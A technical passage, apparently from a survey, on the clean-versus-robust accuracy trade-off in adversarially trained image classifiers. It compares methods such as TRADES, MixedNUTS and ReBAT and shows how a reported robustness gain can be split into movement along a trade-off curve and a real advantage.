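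Wang and colleagues then gave the network two sets of batch normalisation, one for w = 0 and one for all other values. With this change, a single SVHN network ranged from 94.43% clean and 62.16% robust accuracy to 97.07% clean and 37.32% robust accuracy. Its curve came close to that of the separately trained networks and in places surpassed it. The network also worked at values of w not used in training, such as 0.15 and 0.7.

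OAT makes it cheap to draw a whole curve, but the curve belongs to the adjustable network and may differ from that of ordinary PGD adversarial training. Kundu and colleagues compared the two, together with two later adjustable methods. FLOAT adds scaled noise to the network's weights instead of transforming its features. Kundu and colleagues' own method, SMART, also adds noise and uses partly separate sets of weights for clean and perturbed images. The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy:

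| Method | w = 0 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training, one network per w | 94.81% / 0.84% | 87.43% / 55.72% |
| OAT | 92.82% / 21.72% | 88.15% / 53.67% |
| FLOAT | 95.22% / 21.97% | 89.01% / 56.31% |
| SMART | 95.26% / 19.36% | 89.04% / 57.84% |

At w = 0, the adjustable networks keep about 20% robust accuracy, presumably because the same parameters are also trained on perturbed images at other values of w. So a given w produces different trade-offs in different methods, as does a given β.

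FLOAT and SMART dominate PGD adversarial training at both ends of their trade-off curves, but OAT doesn't dominate it at either end. The robust accuracies of FLOAT and SMART at w = 1 still need a stronger test, because random noise in a network can cause gradient masking.

### Mixing a standard and a robust network

A user can also obtain a trade-off curve from two finished networks. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, average the probabilities that a standard network g and a robust network h assign to each class i:

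mixed probability of class i = (1 − α) · gᵢ(x) + α · hᵢ(x)

The trade-off parameter α is the weight of the robust network in the mixture, which is the standard network at α = 0 and the robust one at α = 1. Changing α requires no training, but both networks have to run on every image.

The robust network needs at least half the weight. The mixture prefers the true class y to another class i when

(1 − α)(g_y − gᵢ) + α(h_y − hᵢ) > 0

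Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so an attack can push the standard network's lead for the true class, g_y − gᵢ, no lower than −1. In that worst case, the mixture's answer is safe only if the robust network's lead, h_y − hᵢ, is at least (1 − α)/α. A lead can't be larger than 1, so this requires α ≥ 1/2. With a smaller α, a standard network that is certain of a wrong class outweighs even a fully confident robust network.

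Bai and colleagues prove that the lead of (1 − α)/α is sufficient and that no weaker condition is enough without assumptions about the standard network. In practice, attacks come very close to the worst case. When PGD-20 made their standard ResNet-18 misclassify CIFAR-10 images, the network's average lead for the wrong class was 0.998.

For the same reason, they mix probabilities rather than logits, the raw outputs that a network converts into probabilities. Logits have no upper limit, so a standard network under attack could outweigh the robust one at any α below 1.

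A mixture can work well because the robust network tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Under PGD-20, the robust ResNet-18 had an average lead of 0.77 on the images it classified correctly. On the clean images it misclassified, the wrong class led by an average of only 0.43. The standard network had an average lead of 0.98 on the clean images it classified correctly. The table below applies these averages to two hypothetical images. In the first, an attack has made the standard network fully confident in a wrong class. The second is a clean image that only the robust network misclassifies. Each number is the true class's lead in the mixture, and a negative number means a wrong answer.

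| α | Attacked image | Clean image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.115 | +0.275 |
| 0.6 | +0.062 | +0.134 |
| 0.8 | +0.416 | −0.148 |

At α = 0.6, the mixture gets both images right, although each network alone gets one of them wrong.

The accuracies measured across values of α fit this account. The standard network had 95.28% clean accuracy and 0.10% accuracy under PGD-20, while the robust network had 83.53% and 44.17%. When α was around 0.5, the mixture's accuracy under attack rose quickly from near zero to more than 30%. Above 0.5, its clean accuracy fell much more slowly.

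Bai and colleagues also compared mixing with TRADES. They mixed TRADES networks trained with β = 0 and β = 6 and plotted the result against TRADES itself at β = 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 6. The two curves meet at the ends, where the networks are identical, and the mixture is well above TRADES in between. The TRADES curve has no points between β = 0.3 and β = 6, where β is usually set. The β = 1 network of Zhang and colleagues, which has the same architecture, partly fills this gap. The mixture's curve passes through about 89.19% clean and 53.73% PGD-20 accuracy, which is 0.6 and 4.6 points higher than that network.

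For robust networks with a known limit on how fast their probabilities can change, the mixture also comes with a guarantee. If K is the sum of the limits for classes y and i, and m is the robust network's lead on the original image, then no perturbation smaller than

( m − (1 − α)/α ) / K

can make the mixture prefer class i. With a lead of 0.8, the guaranteed radius is 0.8/K for the robust network alone, 0.55/K at α = 0.8 and only 0.13/K at α = 0.6. The guarantee shrinks quickly because it assumes the worst about the standard network.

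α need not be the same for every image. In the full version of adaptive smoothing, a third network looks at the internal features of the other two and chooses α for each input. This adds a component that attackers can target. On CIFAR-100, Bai and colleagues started from a robust network with 69.17% clean and 36.98% AutoAttack accuracy. When they trained the third network on PGD attacks with full gradient access, the mixture had 83.96% clean accuracy but only 26.37% under AutoAttack. Training it on the stronger gradient attacks from AutoAttack gave 80.90% and 32.94%.

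*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) drops the third network and widens the confidence gap directly. It transforms the robust network's logits with a three-parameter function that makes large margins larger and small ones smaller. It also replaces the standard network's probabilities with 1 for the top class and 0 for the rest. The mixture then outputs the standard network's class unless the robust network's transformed probability for another class is higher by at least (1 − α)/α.

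To set the trade-off, the user chooses how much of the robust network's accuracy to keep, for example 98.5%. A search then finds the values of the three parameters that give the best clean accuracy while meeting this target, and calculates α from the result. The search takes less than ten seconds on a laptop once an attack has been run on a small set of images. On CIFAR-10, α was 0.999, yet the standard network still corrected many clean errors, because the transformation had made the robust network's lead tiny in most cases where it was wrong. α therefore can't be compared between the two mixing methods either.

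Replacing probabilities with ones and zeros removes the gradient that attacks need, so Bai and colleagues attacked MixedNUTS through a differentiable substitute. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy was 42.97% when the attack used the gradient of the logit transformation and 41.80% when it largely bypassed the transformation, and they report the lower figure.

On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS had 83.08% clean and 41.80% AutoAttack accuracy, while adaptive smoothing with the same two base networks had 85.21% and 38.72%. The MixedNUTS paper emphasises that its method gave up less robustness, but the method also gained less clean accuracy. Neither result is better on both measures, so ranking the two methods would require comparing their robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy.

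### Choosing between two networks at random

There is an even simpler way to combine two networks, which provides a useful baseline for all the others. For each image, use network 1 with probability p and network 2 otherwise. Call their clean accuracies c₁ and c₂ and their robust accuracies r₁ and r₂. The expected clean accuracy is exactly the weighted average:

clean accuracy = p·c₁ + (1 − p)·c₂

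For robust accuracy, suppose that the attacker knows both networks and p but has to choose the perturbation before the draw. Let a₁(δ) be 1 if network 1 is right under perturbation δ and 0 if it is wrong, and define a₂(δ) in the same way. The attacker looks for the δ that minimises p·a₁(δ) + (1 − p)·a₂(δ). A single perturbation has to serve against both networks, so it can't do better for the attacker than two perturbations chosen separately:

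min over δ of [ p·a₁(δ) + (1 − p)·a₂(δ) ] ≥ p · min over δ of a₁(δ) + (1 − p) · min over δ of a₂(δ)

Averaged over all images, the right-hand side is p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₂, so the expected robust accuracy is at least this weighted average. If the attacker sees the draw first, they can choose the best perturbation for the selected network, and the two sides are equal.

The exact difference follows from sorting the images by which networks an attacker can defeat. If both networks are robust on an image, the random choice is always right. If only network 1 is robust, it is right with probability p, and if only network 2 is robust, with probability 1 − p. These cases add up to the weighted average. The random choice does better only on images where the attacker can defeat each network but has no perturbation that defeats both. There, the attacker's best option is to defeat the network that is more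 likely to be drawn. If s is the share of such images,

expected robust accuracy = p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₂ + s · min(p, 1 − p)

Given two trained networks, one can reach every point on the straight line between their points on the trade-off plot without a new training method. By this criterion, a new method whose point falls below that line is not an improvement, even if neither network dominates it.

The WideResNet-34-10 results above contain two such points, APART and Free-8, which are on the Pareto front of the trained networks but below the line between PGD-10 and ATTA-10. Using the PGD-10 network for a random 36% of images and the ATTA-10 network for the rest would match APART's clean accuracy of 84.75% and give at least 51.7% robust accuracy, compared with APART's 51.10%. Mixing the same two networks to match Free-8's clean accuracy would give about 49.6% robust accuracy, compared with Free-8's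 47.68%. APART's shortfall is small enough to be noise, and its main attraction is that it trained about four times as fast as either PGD-10 or ATTA-10.

The methods that combine two kinds of training in one system do much better than a random choice. OAT's CIFAR-10 results are 3 to 6 points above the line between the separately trained networks at w = 0 and w = 1. For MixedNUTS, the relevant line runs between its own two base networks. The standard networks all have 0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, so the line is steep:

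| Dataset | Clean accuracy of MixedNUTS | Robust accuracy of MixedNUTS | Random choice at the same clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.19% | 69.71% | 45.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.08% | 41.80% | 21.9% |
| ImageNet | 81.48% | 58.50% | 38.6% |

MixedNUTS uses the robust network's confidence to decide which network to follow, while a random draw doesn't depend on the image. Using that confidence adds 20 to 25 points of robust accuracy here. The last column assumes the attacker sees the draw, so a random choice could do somewhat better against an attacker who doesn't.

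The line between two networks is easy to beat when they are far apart, and tuning a method properly usually gives a better trade-off. In the 2019 TRADES sweep, the β = 2 network had about 1.5 points more robust accuracy than a random choice between the β = 1 and β = 5 networks would give at the same clean accuracy.

The random choice also has drawbacks in practice. Its accuracy is an expectation, and the same image can get different answers at different times. An attacker who can keep submitting an image will eventually get an answer from the weaker network. A stricter criterion counts an image as correct only if every possible draw gives the right answer. Both networks must then be robust on the image, so robust accuracy can't exceed the smaller of r₁ and r₂, and clean accuracy can't exceed the smaller of c₁ and c₂. Under that criterion, the random choice can no longer reach the points on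 the line between the two networks. For example, a random choice between a standard and a robust network would have almost no robust accuracy.

### Methods without a declared trade-off parameter

In their comparison with TRADES, Bai and colleagues plotted two other methods as single points because neither has an explicit setting for the trade-off. Instance adaptive adversarial training (IAAT) chooses a separate training radius for each image. Properly learned smoothening (PLS) averages the network's weights during training and smooths its outputs. The IAAT network had 89.19% clean and 53.73% robust accuracy, and the curve for the mixture of TRADES networks passes through the same point.

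Both methods nevertheless have trade-off curves. A researcher could move along them by scaling all of IAAT's radii, changing the radius of the adversarial training on which PLS builds, or adding a weighted clean loss to either method. Other training choices, such as stopping the training attack early or changing the noise level in randomised smoothing, can have a similar effect. A researcher could also mix a trained IAAT network with a standard network without retraining either. Even a random choice between the two can reach any point on the line between their two points.

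## When is a reported robustness gain only a move along the curve?

Papers usually compare a new method with older ones using a single operating point for each method on each dataset and network. If the new method has higher robust accuracy but lower clean accuracy, it may only be closer to the robust end of an equally good curve.

### Three ways two curves can lie

Assume for now that both curves fall, so neither method can raise its robust accuracy without losing clean accuracy. The new method's curve can lie above the old method's throughout, cross it, or coincide with it. The table gives invented robust accuracies for each case.

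| Clean accuracy | Old method | New method, above throughout | New method, crossing | New method, coinciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 44% | 46% | 47% | 44% |
| 84% | 50% | 52% | 51% | 50% |
| 80% | 53% | 55% | 52% | 53% |

When the new method's curve is above the old one's throughout, the new method has two points more robust accuracy at each matched clean accuracy. But a paper that compares the new method at 80% clean accuracy with the old one at 88% will report a gain of 11 points, and a paper that compares the new method at 88% with the old one at 80% will report a loss of 7. When the curves coincide, the methods are equally good, but the same two comparisons show a gain of 9 points and a loss of 9. When the curves cross, the comparisons show a gain of 8 points and a loss of 6. Neither method is better overall in this case, because at matched clean accuracy the new one leads by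 three points at 88% and trails by one at 80%.

Either method can therefore rank first on robust accuracy alone in each of the three cases. The ranking is meaningful if researchers tune both methods for the highest robust accuracy they can reach, regardless of clean accuracy, because they are then comparing the peaks of the two curves. If the most robust setting in the table is the one with 80% clean accuracy, the method with the upper curve wins when one curve is above the other, the methods tie when the curves coincide, and the old method wins by 53% to 52% when the curves cross. But that last result would mislead a user who needs 84% clean accuracy, where the new method has higher robust accuracy.

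Looking at clean accuracy as well helps most when one point dominates the other. Suppose the old method is at (c₁, r₁) and the new one is at (c₂, r₂), with c₂ ≥ c₁ and r₂ > r₁. Both curves fall as clean accuracy rises, so at any clean accuracy between c₁ and c₂, the new method's robust accuracy is at least r₂ and the old method's is at most r₁. The new method therefore leads by at least r₂ − r₁ over the whole interval. This rules out coinciding curves with only one point per method, though the curves may still cross outside the interval. If neither point dominates, all three arrangements remain possible.

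### Splitting a gain in two

Write O(c) and N(c) for the robust accuracy that the old and the new method reach at clean accuracy c. If a paper reports the old method at (c₁, r₁) and the new one at (c₂, r₂), the gain in robust accuracy splits as follows:

r₂ − r₁ = [ r₂ − N(c₁) ] + [ N(c₁) − r₁ ]

A reported gain in robust accuracy is the sum of two parts. The first is the change in the new method's robust accuracy as it moves along its own curve from the old method's clean accuracy to its reported clean accuracy. The second is the new method's advantage in robust accuracy over the old method at the same clean accuracy. If the two curves coincide, the second part is zero and the whole gain comes from moving along the curve.

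The split can also follow the old method's curve, so that the matching takes place at the new method's clean accuracy:

r₂ − r₁ = [ O(c₂) − r₁ ] + [ r₂ − O(c₂) ]

The two versions agree only if the gap between the curves is the same at c₁ and c₂. In the crossing example, the new method at 80% clean accuracy has 8 points more robust accuracy than the old method at 88%. If movement is measured along the new curve, it accounts for 5 of those points, and the new method's advantage is 3. If movement is measured along the old curve, it accounts for 9 points, and the advantage is −1. Both are correct, because the first compares the methods at 88% clean accuracy and the second at 80%.

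### TRADES against PGD adversarial training

The most influential comparison of this kind is the one with which Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES. On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10, they reported:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

In the main reported comparison, TRADES at β = 6 has 9.57 points higher robust accuracy than PGD adversarial training and 2.38 points lower clean accuracy.

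To split the gain, we need to estimate the robust accuracy of TRADES at 87.30% clean accuracy. On a straight line between the two TRADES networks, robust accuracy rises by 2.0 points for each point of clean accuracy lost. Starting from the β = 1 network, a loss of 1.34 points of clean accuracy gives a robust accuracy of 51.8%. So about 4.8 points of the gain remain at matched clean accuracy, and the other 4.8 come from moving along the TRADES curve.

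The line probably understates TRADES. On the 2019 ResNet-18, the β = 2 network was about a third of the way along the line between β = 1 and β = 5, and 1.5 points above it. The matched point on the WideResNet is also about a third of the way along its line. If the WideResNet's curve rises above its line by the same amount, the advantage is 6.3 points and the movement is 3.3 points.

This table shows some advantage for TRADES even without interpolation. Its β = 1 network has higher clean and robust accuracy than the PGD network, so TRADES leads by at least 2.1 points of robust accuracy at every clean accuracy from 87.30% to 88.64%.

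How the gain divides between an advantage at matched clean accuracy and movement along the curve depends heavily on the baseline's clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained their own version of the PGD baseline, on the same architecture, for a different test in which the attacker uses another network's gradients. That version had 85.49% clean accuracy, but they don't give its robust accuracy under the attack used in the table. If it was also 47.04%, the advantage at matched clean accuracy would be 8.4 points and the movement along the curve only 1.1. A difference of less than two points in the baseline's clean accuracy would therefore shift 3.6 points of the gain from movement to advantage.

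Splitting along the baseline's curve instead requires a PGD network at 84.92% clean accuracy, which the paper doesn't include. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023), a study of overfitting in adversarial training, allows a rough estimate. It reports results for a PreActResNet-18, a variant of the ResNet-18, with PGD adversarial training and weight averaging. Raising the training radius from 8/255 to 10/255 late in training lowered clean accuracy from 83.50% to 80.66% and raised PGD-20 accuracy from 55.05% to 56.63%, a gain of about 0.56 points of robust accuracy per point of clean accuracy lost. At this rate, the PGD baseline would gain only 1.3 points by dropping to 84.92%, and TRADES would keep an advantage of about 8.2 points. This estimate is only indicative because the rate comes from a smaller network and a different recipe. It suggests that PGD adversarial training, with the radius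 as its only trade-off parameter, has a flatter curve than TRADES in this region.

### How much of the remainder was early stopping?

All these splits take the 2019 baseline as given. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that it was much weaker than it needed to be. During PGD adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks shortly after the first learning rate cut, then declines even as the network continues to improve on perturbed training images. They call this robust overfitting. Early stopping, which means keeping the network from around the peak, avoids most of the damage.

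The two methods in the 2019 table had used different training schedules. According to *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, the original PGD recipe ran for 200 epochs without early stopping. The TRADES code cut the learning rate at epoch 75 and stopped at epoch 76.

With early stopping, Rice and colleagues' PGD network had 57.7% robust accuracy under the PGD-20 test from the TRADES paper, compared with the 56.6% reported for TRADES. Under their own, slightly stronger version of the attack, the figures were 56.8% and 55.0%. They give the network's depth as 28, whereas Zhang and colleagues give 34, but a shallower network is unlikely to explain a better result. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from a best of 55.9% to 49.4%.

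The best PGD network was chosen by its accuracy on the test images, which could inflate its reported accuracy. In a separate experiment with a smaller network, choosing on 1,000 images held out from training instead lowered the result by only 0.2 points, so the selection explains little of the improvement.

This comparison also uses robust accuracy alone and so doesn't place the early-stopped PGD network relative to the TRADES curve. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* supplies the clean accuracies for both methods on a WideResNet-34-10, at the checkpoint with the best PGD-20 accuracy on held-out images and at the end of training:

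| Method and checkpoint | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training, final | 87.04% | 48.54% | 45.87% |
| PGD adversarial training, best | 86.38% | 56.62% | 51.94% |
| TRADES, final | 84.89% | 47.38% | 45.62% |
| TRADES, best | 84.23% | 56.02% | 52.76% |

The PGD network from the final checkpoint is close to the 2019 baseline, and the TRADES network from the best checkpoint is close to the 2019 TRADES result. Between these two networks, TRADES gains 7.5 points of robust accuracy under PGD-20, which is most of the gain originally reported. That gain disappears when both networks come from the best checkpoint or both come from the final one. At the best checkpoints, PGD adversarial training dominates TRADES under PGD-20, while under AutoAttack TRADES has 0.8 points more robust accuracy and 2.2 points less clean accuracy. At the final checkpoints, PGD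 adversarial training dominates under both attacks.

Early stopping also lowers clean accuracy. With PGD adversarial training on this network, clean accuracy fell by 0.7 points and accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 6.1. On the smaller PreActResNet-18, clean accuracy fell by 3.1 points and accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 5.2, so part of the robustness gain on that network could itself be a move along the trade-off curve.

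*One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) gives the most careful of these comparisons, with three runs per method and early stopping for all. On WideResNet-34-10, PGD adversarial training had 85.6% clean and 51.9% AutoAttack accuracy, and TRADES had 84.2% and 52.9%. TRADES was 1.0 point higher in robust accuracy and 1.4 points lower in clean accuracy. It has an advantage at matched clean accuracy only if it can regain those 1.4 points while losing less than 1.0 point of robust accuracy, or about 0.7 points for each point of clean accuracy regained.

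The evidence on that exchange rate is ambiguous. The 2019 WideResNet's average rate of 2.0 would put TRADES behind, but the lower rates of 0.33 and 0.63 at the robust end of the 2019 ResNet-18 sweep would put it slightly ahead. The two AutoAttack accuracies have standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.5, so the curves are too close to tell apart here.

The result differs by network and dataset. In the same study, TRADES had higher clean and robust accuracy than PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18 (82.5% clean and 48.8% robust, against 81.6% and 48.0%). On SVHN, it gained 3.8 points of robust accuracy and lost 1.1 points of clean accuracy, a much better trade than on the WideResNet. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy was slightly higher than that of PGD adversarial training and its robust accuracy slightly lower.

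Early stopping is probably the largest cause of the 2019 gap, but other training details matter too. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* notes that the TRADES code and the code from Rice and colleagues also differed in weight decay, the random start of the training attack, and how batch normalisation behaves during that attack. In its experiments, the two sets of choices could change robust accuracy by about 5 points.

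Some of these details act like hidden trade-off parameters. During the training attack, batch normalisation can use either the current batch's statistics, as in Rice and colleagues' code, or stored averages, as in the TRADES code. Switching to stored averages raised a WideResNet-34-10's clean accuracy from 86.07% to 87.38% and lowered its AutoAttack accuracy from 52.19% to 51.93%. Two papers that used the same method but differed in this setting would report slightly different trade-offs.

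### Stopping the training attack early

Early stopping can also apply to the attack inside the training loop. In the method from *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, PGD stops soon after the network first misclassifies the perturbed image, instead of taking all its steps. The number of further steps it may take is set by a tolerance that increases during training. The network therefore sees milder perturbations, particularly at the start.

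*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* tested this on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, using three schedules for the tolerance:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten steps | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| Stops early, tolerance rises at epochs 40 and 70 | 86.52% | 52.65% | 46.60% |
| Stops early, tolerance rises at epochs 40 and 100 | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% |
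| Stops early, tolerance rises at epochs 60 and 100 | 85.67% | 52.90% | 45.96% |

Under PGD-10, the first schedule gains 4.0 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.9 points of robust accuracy. The second looks even better, losing less than 0.4 points of robust accuracy. Under AutoAttack, the first loses 1.9 points and the second 2.5. PGD-10, the weaker attack, therefore misses about half of the first schedule's loss and most of the second's. It also ranks the schedules incorrectly for robustness, since the first has lower robust accuracy than the second under PGD-10 but higher under AutoAttack.

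The first schedule's loss of robustness still looks small, at about 0.5 points of AutoAttack accuracy for each point of clean accuracy gained. MMA, which adapts the perturbation size to each image to push the decision boundary away from it, also gained clean accuracy but lost much more robust accuracy per point. In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, MMA on a PreActResNet-18 had 85.5% clean and 37.2% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 81.6% and 48.0% for PGD adversarial training, a loss of 2.8 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy gained.

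The baselines in the two studies are within a point of each other in clean and robust accuracy, so the studies can be roughly compared. The network from the first early-stopping schedule has one point more clean accuracy and over nine points more robust accuracy than the MMA network. Ranking by robust accuracy would place both methods below PGD adversarial training and hide the possibility that one of them improves on the PGD trade-off curve.

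It is still unclear whether stopping the attack early improves on that curve. The natural comparison is with ordinary PGD adversarial training that uses a smaller training radius, tuned to give 86.5% clean accuracy. If that network had less than 46.6% AutoAttack accuracy, early stopping would be better at matched clean accuracy, even though its robust accuracy is lower than the original baseline's. Otherwise, early stopping would only be another way to move along the curve.

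### A larger training radius for ReBAT

*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* proposed ReBAT, a method to reduce robust overfitting. ReBAT cuts the learning rate less sharply than usual and adds a loss term that keeps the network's predictions close to those of a second network, whose parameters are a running average of the first network's. A variant, ReBAT++, raises the training radius to 10/255 after the first learning rate cut, while the test radius stays at 8/255.

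Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18. The other rows below come from the original paper and also use a PreActResNet-18 unless stated otherwise. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy.

| Dataset and study | ReBAT | ReBAT with the larger radius |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wang and Liu | 82.09% / 50.72% | 77.57% / 50.91% |
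| CIFAR-10, original | 81.86% / 51.13% | 78.71% / 51.49% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10, original | 85.25% / 54.78% | 81.65% / 54.80% |
| CIFAR-100, original | 56.13% / 27.60% | 52.44% / 27.49% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, original | 48.28% / 20.54% | 45.10% / 20.67% |

The larger radius ranks first by AutoAttack accuracy in four of the five rows, but it leads by at most 0.4 points and its clean accuracy is 3 to 5 points lower. In Wang and Liu's experiment, robust accuracy rose by 0.2 points while clean accuracy fell by 4.5. On CIFAR-100, the larger radius was worse on both measures.

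The original paper acknowledges the loss of clean accuracy but still describes ReBAT++ as more robust. PGD-20 results are again more favourable than AutoAttack results. In Wang and Liu's experiment, the larger radius raised PGD-20 accuracy by 1.0 point, five times the gain under AutoAttack. They advise against the larger radius because it lowered both of the averages they use to combine clean and robust accuracy.

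The two networks belong to the same method, so the difference between them is pure movement. The movement buys almost nothing because the curve is nearly flat there. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* also varied the late training radius for PGD adversarial training with weight averaging, again on a PreActResNet-18:

| Training radius after the first learning-rate cut | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
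|---|---|---|
| 10/255 | 80.66% | 50.89% |
| 12/255 | 78.17% | 50.99% |
| 14/255 | 73.92% | 50.28% |
| 16/255 | 69.51% | 49.58% |

From 10/255 to 12/255, clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points and AutoAttack accuracy rose by 0.1. Above 12/255, both fell. Researchers who choose settings by robust accuracy alone will pick 12/255, although the gain is smaller than the usual variation between runs.

With the original radius, ReBAT itself had 81.86% clean and 51.13% AutoAttack accuracy in its own paper, both higher than the 81.61% and 47.51% of early-stopped PGD adversarial training. ReBAT++ gains 3.98 points of AutoAttack accuracy over that baseline. If robust accuracy falls as clean accuracy rises between ReBAT's two settings, at least 3.6 of those points remain at matched clean accuracy, and at most 0.4 come from moving along the curve. Most of the gain over the baseline is therefore an advantage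 of the method, even though the step from ReBAT to ReBAT++ is not.

### When the new point is behind the old curve

A gain under a weaker attack can disappear under a stronger one and leave only the loss of clean accuracy. This happened with MART, which resembles TRADES but gives more weight to the divergence term on images whose true class the network finds less likely. Wang and Liu compared it with PGD adversarial training on a ResNet-18, with early stopping for both:

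| Method (CIFAR-10) | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 82.92% | 50.61% | 46.74% |
| MART | 77.93% | 53.00% | 46.70% |

MART raised PGD-20 accuracy by 2.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 5.0 points. A larger training radius had a similar effect in the experiments with weight averaging, where going from 8/255 to 12/255 raised PGD-20 accuracy by 2.0 points and lowered clean accuracy by 5.3 points. So even on PGD-20, the weaker test, MART's gain could be a move along the trade-off curve that the baseline could also have made.

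Under AutoAttack, MART and PGD adversarial training are level on robust accuracy, but PGD adversarial training has 5 points more clean accuracy. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* reports results even less favourable to MART. On CIFAR-10, PGD adversarial training has higher clean and robust accuracy than MART on both networks tested. On the WideResNet-34-10, it reaches 85.6% clean and 51.9% robust accuracy, compared with MART's 81.5% and 50.4%. MART did better on SVHN, where its robust accuracy was 1.3 points higher than that of PGD adversarial training, though its clean accuracy was 2.9 points lower.

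These results are stronger evidence against MART's usual setting than against the method itself. Wang and Liu used a weight of 6 on its divergence term, following the original paper. If that weight is past the peak of MART's curve, a smaller one would raise clean accuracy without lowering robust accuracy. The earlier dominance argument assumed that robust accuracy falls as clean accuracy rises, so it doesn't hold for a network past the peak.

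GAIRAT, which gives more weight to images near the decision boundary, is a more extreme case. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) found that it is weak against attacks that rescale the network's outputs. In the WideResNet comparison, it had 83.0% clean accuracy and 41.8% AutoAttack accuracy. Its AutoAttack accuracy was 10 points below that of PGD adversarial training, so its reported robustness gain was not even a move along the trade-off curve.

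### When one point is enough

Researchers can reasonably defend reporting single points, partly because measuring a whole curve takes so much computing time. According to *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, one epoch of PGD adversarial training on a PreActResNet-18 takes about 132 seconds on a single graphics card, so 200 epochs take over seven hours. Comparing two methods at five settings each, with three runs per setting, would take about nine days on that card. Larger networks and datasets would take much longer.

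A whole curve is also unnecessary when the new point dominates the old one. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* proposed SOVR, which applies a stricter loss to the images in each batch that are hardest for the network. The study compared SOVR with PGD adversarial training and TRADES under three recipes on CIFAR-10. The second recipe uses AWP, which perturbs the network's parameters as well as the images during training. The third adds a million synthetic images and uses a WideResNet-28-10 instead of a WideResNet-34-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy.

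| Recipe | PGD adversarial training | TRADES | SOVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.6% / 51.9% | 84.2% / 52.9% | 85.0% / 53.1% |
| With AWP | 87.8% / 55.0% | 84.9% / 55.6% | 86.9% / 56.0% |
| With synthetic images | 88.5% / 59.3% | 86.1% / 60.1% | 88.1% / 60.9% |

SOVR's average results dominate those of TRADES in every row, so a user of TRADES at these settings could switch and expect to lose neither clean nor robust accuracy. The evidence is stronger for the second and third recipes, where SOVR leads by about 2 points of clean accuracy, than for the first, where its 0.2-point lead in robust accuracy is within the noise. The conclusion applies only to clean accuracies between those of the two methods, for example from 84.9% to 86.9% with AWP.

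The same results don't show whether SOVR has a better trade-off than PGD adversarial training. In all three rows, SOVR's robust accuracy is 1.0 to 1.6 points higher, but its clean accuracy is 0.4 to 0.9 points lower. To find out how much of the robustness gain is more than a move along the curve, researchers would have to tune one method to match the other's clean accuracy.

Even dominance can depend on whose results represent the older method. Wang and Liu combined ReBAT with their own loss term, which makes the network's outputs change steadily between the clean and the perturbed image. On CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, the combination had 82.63% clean and 51.00% AutoAttack accuracy. This dominates their own run of ReBAT (82.09% and 50.72%) but not the original ReBAT result (81.86% and 51.13%), which has higher robust accuracy. The two ReBAT results differ by 0.4 points in robust accuracy,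 more than the claimed improvement of 0.3 points.

A single comparison is also enough when the application fixes the required clean accuracy. Suppose a user needs at least 84.5% on a WideResNet-34-10 and wants the most robust network that meets this requirement. With the standard recipe, TSOVR, which combines SOVR with TRADES, has the highest AutoAttack accuracy in the SOVR study at 53.3%, but its clean accuracy is only 83.1%. TRADES also falls short, at 84.2%. Of the study's networks that meet the requirement, SOVR is the most robust. A lower β might bring TRADES up to 84.5%, and one well-chosen additional setting could test this. The user doesn't need to know how the methods compare at 80% or 90% clean accuracy.

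Other users may have no fixed requirement but know roughly what share q of their inputs will be attacked. The expected accuracy of a network with clean accuracy c and robust accuracy r is then at least (1 − q)·c + q·r. By this measure, the 2019 TRADES network at β = 6 is better than the PGD baseline of that year if attackers perturb more than about 20% of the inputs. The larger radius in Wang and Liu's test of ReBAT is better only if attackers perturb more than 96%. This calculation needs only one point for each network because the user is choosing between finished networks. Choosing between training methods is different because the user could still tune each method to suit the expected share of attacks.

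## How should whole curves be measured, compared and summarised?

Researchers who propose a training method usually don't know what clean accuracy its users will need. They can either combine each network's clean and robust accuracy into one score or compare the methods' whole curves. Any single score sets how many points of clean accuracy one point of robust accuracy is worth, and the two scores in common use set this differently.

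### Scores for a single network

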